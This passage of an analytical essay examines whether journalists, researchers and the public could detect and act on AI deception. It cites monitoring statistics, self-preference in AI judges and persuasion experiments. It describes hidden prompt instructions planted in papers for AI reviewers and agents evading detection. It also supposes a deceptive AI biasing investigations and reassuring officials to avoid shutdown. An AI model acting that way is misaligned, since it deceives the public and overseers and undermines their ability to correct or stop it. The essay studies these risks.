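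Anthropic also depends on software to decide which agent activity people see. According to Raj, its monitoring system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passes about 50 of the most urgent to humans. If 100 of the flagged transcripts showed real deception and the software ranked them no better than chance, the reviewers would have about a 5 per cent chance of seeing even one.

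### Models that favour their own work

Developers often use one model to grade another's answers because human graders are slow and expensive. But a model may overrate its own work. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that GPT-4 and Llama 2 rated their own summaries higher than other systems' even when people considered them equally good. Training a model to recognise its own writing made the preference stronger.

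*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. If a model picks its own answer in 60 of 100 pairs, and careful human graders pick the model's answer in 55, only about five percentage points of the preference look like bias. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) also questions the usual tests for this bias.

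Changing only the labels on answers avoids this problem because the quality of the text stays the same. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that such labels bias AI judges in both directions. This is consistent with the finding that coding agents graded identical work differently when it carried a rival's name. Hiding the author's name is a simple precaution, but it won't help if the judge recognises its own style.

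### Researchers and peer reviewers

Academic researchers could check the developers' claims, but they use AI too. The publisher Wiley surveyed more than 2,400 researchers in 2025, and 84 per cent said they used AI in their work, up from 57 per cent a year earlier. The people who study AI most closely may rely on it even more. Raj reports that Claude collaborates on or leads more than 90 per cent of Anthropic's research and development.

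A biased literature search could hide a paper showing that a safety test doesn't work. A biased analysis tool could suggest reasonable-looking choices, such as which results to exclude as outliers, that all favour one conclusion. A researcher might catch either problem by repeating the work without the tool, but would then lose most of the time it saved.

Peer review should provide a second check. *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang et al., 2024) estimated that language models had written or substantially changed between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the text in reviews for four AI conferences. In late 2025 Pangram, a company that sells AI-detection software, classified about 21 per cent of the reviews for another major AI conference as entirely AI-generated.

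In July 2025 the newspaper *Nikkei* found 17 draft research papers containing hidden instructions, some in white text, for AI reviewers to give positive reviews. A human reviewer would not see the instructions or obey them. An AI system that wrote research papers could use the same trick on AI reviewers.

### How easily people accept a machine's answer

Many newsrooms rely on human oversight to catch AI mistakes. Automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it, weakens this protection.

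Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, asked volunteers to watch reliable gauges in a simulated cockpit. Some also had a computer aid that was usually right. Volunteers with the aid missed 41 per cent of the events it failed to point out, while those without it missed only 3 per cent. When the aid gave an instruction that the gauges showed was wrong, volunteers followed it about 65 per cent of the time.

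Experience only partly protects against automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023), 27 radiologists classified breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The table shows how often they chose the correct category.

| Radiologists | Suggestion was right | Suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
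| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Reporters might be more suspicious of a chatbot than radiologists are of a medical tool, especially when investigating the company that made it. But they usually have less time and nothing like a scan to check its answers against. If the chatbot were accurate on every other subject, reporters would also come to trust it, and it could exploit that trust when they asked about the company.

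### One investigation from tip to publication

The Reuters story about OpenAI's agents on the German wiki shows where a biased tool could interfere with an investigation:

1. **The tip.** Two researchers found the wiki by searching the internet. A biased search tool could have left it out of the results, and they would not have known that anything was missing.
2. **The evidence.** An AI summary could have called the agents' edits spam and skipped the messages about avoiding detection.
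3. **The suspect.** An assistant could have exaggerated the doubts about whether the agents' names pointed to OpenAI, or suggested another company.
4. **The confirmation.** A tool has little influence over a conversation with insiders, but a reporter who uploads notes to a company's chatbot may reveal the investigation, or even a source, to that company.
5. **The draft.** A writing tool could have softened the claims, or a fact-checking tool could have marked true ones as unsupported. An editor who knew the evidence would have had a good chance of noticing.

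The early steps of an investigation look the most vulnerable, because an investigator who never finds the evidence has no reason to suspect the AI tool. Once a reporter is talking to insiders, other sources could contradict it.

### Mixing tools and checking by hand

Investigators can reduce their dependence by using tools from several companies, though this helps less against biases that the tools share.

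Journalists, auditors and researchers can also run an open model on their own computers, as Hugging Face did after the attack on its servers. The model's developer then can't see the investigation or change the answers during it, but any bias from the model's training remains. A Chinese model might show little bias toward an American company but still give the same reassuring account of AI in general as that company does.

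Reporters can also read the decisive evidence themselves. The wiki's pages were public, the *New York Times* saw the OpenAI employees' messages, and *Information Age* reconstructed the Medicare breach from documents released to parliament. AI may have helped with some of this work, but in each case people could check the main facts without it.

That becomes harder as the evidence grows. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack spent six days on site. To read all the agents' messages and files in that time, each would have had to read nearly 4,000 a day.

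Reading a random sample is more practical. Suppose an AI tool goes through the wiki's 15,000 edits and wrongly dismisses 200 important ones. A reporter who reads 300 edits chosen at random has a 98 per cent chance of seeing at least one of the 200. If only two edits matter, the chance falls to about 4 per cent, and the reporter would do better to find an insider who knows where to look.

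## Whether the public would believe an exposé

Reporters who publish an exposé despite biased tools and cautious editors still have to convince their readers, many of whom will have heard the opposite from an assistant they use every day. Even readers who believe the story may not care, or may care but do nothing.

### Six sources that are really one

The 2026 forum essay on persuasive AI describes a hypothetical politician whose AI falsely tells her that a long-serving adviser is undermining her. Her chief of staff has noticed that the adviser is often away. A think tank's charts show that his advice was bad, and she gets emails from voters demanding action on an issue he told her to ignore. The AI wrote, selected or promoted much of this evidence, and when she asks for the case against its claim, it gives her the weakest arguments available. She also has good reason to trust the AI, because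 her state once spent $40 million on emergency repairs after she ignored its advice. If someone then tells her the truth, she will have to weigh that one argument against many others.

Whether people believe an exposé can depend heavily on whether they recognise that the reports contradicting it share a source. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that AI systems are deceiving the public. She sees six reassuring reports, each three times as likely to appear if there is no deception as if there is. She then reads an exposé that is 20 times as likely to appear if there is deception as if there is not. If she knows that all six reports come from one AI, she counts them as one report and ends up thinking the chance of deception is a little over 60 per cent. If she treats them as independent, she puts it at less than 1 per cent.

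AI systems that agree with each other can influence people even when people know they are AIs. In *When AI Gets Persuaded, Humans Follow* (Sasaki and Inaba, 2025), 480 people in Japan discussed their eating habits with an AI persuader. In three of the four groups, a second AI named "Dialogue Agent 'Yuu'" joined as a fellow listener. People changed their attitudes more if the persuader convinced Yuu, and most if they had also had a friendly chat with Yuu beforehand. They were harder to persuade if Yuu remained unconvinced. One dissenting system could therefore protect people, as it did among the AI advisers in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment.

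A commenter on the essay doubts that AI advisers will be very different from human ones. Technical advisers often exaggerate the threats in their own field, and politicians trust them too much or too little, but democracies have coped. The commenter expects them to cope with AI advisers too, unless decisions become too complex for politicians to follow even with rival advisers. The essay's author replies that a human adviser can rarely influence many decision-makers, whereas AI systems could summarise documents and conversations for a whole government. The author adds that politicians have so far done most of the important thinking themselves.

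The commenter also expects developers to control what their systems say about the biggest questions, such as whether AI is misaligned. Such control would restrain a system with its own aims, but a developer with something to hide could also use it to make its systems more reassuring.

Officials have already believed false information from AI. British police who wanted to keep Israeli fans away from a football match cited an earlier match involving the team, but an AI tool had invented that match. The mistake came out, and the local police chief left his post. Anyone could check whether the earlier match had taken place, which is much easier than checking whether AI is under control.

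### A person arguing against an AI

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, by Hackenburg and colleagues, reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI that tried to persuade them, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI. The human persuaders included four world debating champions. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

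The table shows how far each group moved opinion, compared with a chat about something unrelated, and how much further AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

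The last row comes from a separate comparison in which AI did slightly better than in the others. Among people who initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to the various groups of humans.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can provide. Its replies averaged 294 words and took less than a second, while the debaters' averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI's replies to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims in each conversation from about 37 to 12.

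Across the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Participants could also barely tell who was misleading them, as the correlation between a persuader's share of false claims and participants' sense that the persuader had made things up was only 0.05. Someone exposing manipulation would therefore gain little advantage from truth alone in this kind of conversation.

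But an exposer rarely has to type replies to a stranger. A newspaper can spend months preparing an article with as many facts as any chatbot could offer, whereas the experimenters did not let anyone paste in prepared text. An exposer could also use an AI to make the case. Each conversation in the experiments had only one persuader, so the results don't show what happens when someone hears a reassurance and then a rebuttal. The debate experiments come closer to testing this, and they made people modestly more accurate.

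The human persuaders whom AI outperformed were also strangers to the people they were trying to persuade, and Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's lead may not extend to persuaders whom people already know and trust. But some users already know the chatbot. In a June survey by YouGov (2026), one in five American adults under 30 said they had had an ongoing personal friendship with an AI chatbot. They might react to an exposé of that chatbot as people react to an accusation against a friend.

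### How long persuasion lasts

In September 2026 the researchers asked 2,782 participants from the first three experiments for their opinions again, usually about ten months after the conversation. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is indistinguishable from zero. If AI's effect shrank at a constant percentage rate, it halved roughly every three or four months.

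The effects of a single reassuring conversation or a single exposé would therefore wear off. This favours whichever side can repeat its message more often. An assistant could reassure its users every day, while newspapers usually move on to other stories within weeks. However, nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations persuade people further or only remind them of what they have forgotten.

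The effect on behaviour was also temporary. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Those who had talked with an AI gave 21.3 pence more than a comparison group, and those who had talked with a professional canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. About four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on a new donation.

These results concern opinions and gifts, and people may hold on to a fact for longer. Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported in 2024 that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, and that the effect persisted at a two-month follow-up. A 2026 paper by Costello and other colleagues reported that AI can also convince people that conspiracy theories are true. Hackenburg and colleagues cite both papers as evidence of how persuasive AI has become. The first finding suggests that someone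 publishing an honest exposé could use an AI to answer each reader's particular doubts.

An accusation that powerful AI systems are secretly misleading everyone sounds a lot like a conspiracy theory. An AI assistant that is good at talking people out of conspiracy theories might, without intending to deceive, talk them out of a true one. That would depend on whether it judged the evidence or only the type of claim.

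### Calling the evidence fake

Someone accused on the basis of real evidence can claim the evidence is forged. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026) traces the name for this advantage, the liar's dividend, to the legal scholars Chesney and Citron. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, a military commander can dismiss a genuine video of an unlawful order by saying someone cloned his voice. In a trial, the claim can help him even if the judges don't believe it, because the prosecution has to spend time proving the video is real.

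In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2025) ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 Americans to test whether politicians caught in a scandal could regain support by falsely calling the story misinformation. Some of the false claims stressed that nobody could know what was true, and others tried to rally supporters against opponents. They found that both approaches won back support from voters of different parties, and that lying worked better than apologising or staying silent. The lies worked against written reports but were largely ineffective against video. They did not reduce people's general trust in the media, and in a further experiment a fact-check could eliminate the politician's gain.

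Most evidence against an AI system would be written, such as chat logs, test results and internal emails. These are easy to forge, and few readers could tell a real log from a fake. A video brought down Montesinos in Peru, but a deceptive AI may never do anything that a camera could record. Video may also become somewhat less persuasive as people get used to convincing fakes. People exposing an AI system would be more likely to be believed if they published a test that others could repeat, as Grok's users did, or had a trusted outsider quickly confirm the documents.

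People may also be reluctant to believe an accusation made by an AI. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), participants read twelve short statements and guessed which were lies, with the help of predictions from an AI lie detector. They wrongly rejected its confident accusations. The statements were strangers' accounts of experiences such as a hospital stay, and people might be more willing to believe an accusation against a machine or a company. But if the reluctance carries over, an AI that warns people about a rival would have more trouble convincing them than one that tells them not to worry.

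Some people may also misunderstand what an exposé alleges. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's survey *Public Attitudes on AI* (July 2026) found that 41.5 per cent of Americans at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do". Readers who think this could accept every fact about an attack by AI agents and still conclude that a person must have ordered it. They would then blame the wrong party and see no reason to doubt their own assistant.

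### Polls before and after the incidents

Americans already distrusted AI before the attack on Hugging Face became public in July 2026. A February poll by YouGov (2026) asked how much they trusted it. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported a March poll by Quinnipiac, and Çelebi's *Poll shows 71% of Americans think AI is progressing too quickly* (2026) reported a May poll, also by YouGov. Three later polls appeared in The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* and Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The table gives one result from each poll.

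| Month in 2026 | Opinion | Share of Americans |
|---|---|---|
| February | Trust AI little or not at all | 58% |
| March | AI will do more harm than good in their daily lives | 55% |
| May | AI is progressing too quickly | 71% |
| September | AI is having a negative impact on society | 39% |
| October | AI is bad for society | 57% |
| October | AI is developing too fast | 64% |

The polls don't show a clear jump in alarm after the incidents. The share who thought AI was moving too fast was lower in October than in May, but different pollsters asked the question. Comparisons between pollsters are unreliable, as the results on society show. In September 11 per cent called AI's impact positive, while in October 42 per cent said it was good for society. Half of the September respondents were unsure or didn't answer, whereas nearly everyone in October took a side.

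The September Reuters/Ipsos poll is the most useful because it repeats a question. The share who saw a negative impact rose from 36 per cent in August to 39 per cent, the highest since the question was first asked in March. With about 1,300 people in each poll, a three-point rise could easily be chance. Even if the rise was real, the incidents may not have caused it, because Coxon's resignation from Anthropic and the company heads' calls for a slower pace came in the same weeks.

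None of these results directly measures whether people believed the reports of AI misconduct. The closest is from October, when 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking into secure computer systems. Majorities in every partisan group agreed, so people seem to have taken this danger seriously even though President Trump had called warnings about AI a "hoax". But nobody asked them the same question before July, so some or all of them may already have held this view.

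The incidents were also an easy test of whether the public would believe an exposé, because the four developers involved admitted the break-ins. Readers didn't have to choose between an accuser and a company's denial. A company would probably deny an exposé of pacification, perhaps sincerely. Readers might then see it as a dispute between experts and wait for someone to settle it.

### From belief to action

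Concern about AI's dangers has not stopped people from using it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in March Americans were using AI more while thinking worse of it. In October, 57 per cent said AI was bad for society, but 50 per cent said it was good for them personally. People under 30 were among the most critical, with 65 per cent calling it bad for society. Gallup (2026) found that attitudes had cooled most among young adults, a generation in which one in five reports a friendship with a chatbot.

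A person who believes every word of an exposé can still reasonably keep using the assistant. Suppose 100 million people use it, and if all of them stopped, each would avoid $10,000 worth of future harm. If the benefit grows in proportion to the number who stop, one person who stops loses a useful tool and spares herself only a hundredth of a cent's worth of harm. Her choice is easier if she can switch to a safer product.

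Governments can solve this problem by making a rule for everyone, and many Americans want them to. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 per cent worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 per cent said a slowdown would be good, while 13 per cent said it would be bad. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* similarly found that people wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. The Straits Times noted that quick action was unlikely because the president favoured fast development and the House of Representatives was in recess until November. By the end of September, Washington had produced only a voluntary agreement.

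Public distrust has sometimes stopped a technology. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal*, an opinion article, cites Germany's decision to close all its nuclear power plants after the 2011 Fukushima disaster, under pressure from widespread public opposition. But Fukushima was a visible catastrophe, and governments could replace nuclear power with other sources of electricity. An exposé of false reassurance might describe no visible harm, and many businesses and ministries might already depend on the systems it criticised when it appeared.

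Public distrust doesn't always follow the evidence, as the article's example of genetically modified food shows. About 88 per cent of scientists in one survey considered such food safe, yet the share of Americans who agreed fell to 37 per cent in 2014 and 27 per cent in 2020. A public that distrusted AI in this way would be hard to pacify, but also hard to reassure when reassurance was justified. It might believe false exposés as readily as true ones.

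Public wariness alone also may not defeat a campaign of reassurance. A deceptive AI trying to avoid being switched off needs only to keep people from acting, whether or not they like AI. A worried public that keeps using AI and gets no new laws already gives it most of what it needs. It could ignore general opinion and concentrate on reassuring the few officials who can order a shutdown.

Repeated warnings could make inaction more likely if people get tired of them. There is little sign of this so far. Concern in the Reuters/Ipsos series was highest after a summer of bad news, and 69 per cent said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown. But the damage from false alarms might show only after people have spent years hearing about disasters that never came.

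How many false alarms people should tolerate depends on the stakes. If ignoring a true warning does 50 times as much harm as responding to a false one, responding is worthwhile as long as there are fewer than about 50 false warnings for every true one. An independent inspection would do much less harm than shutting down every advanced system, so people should tolerate far more false alarms when an inspection is the response. If their only choices were to ignore a warning or shut everything down, people would probably start ignoring warnings much sooner.
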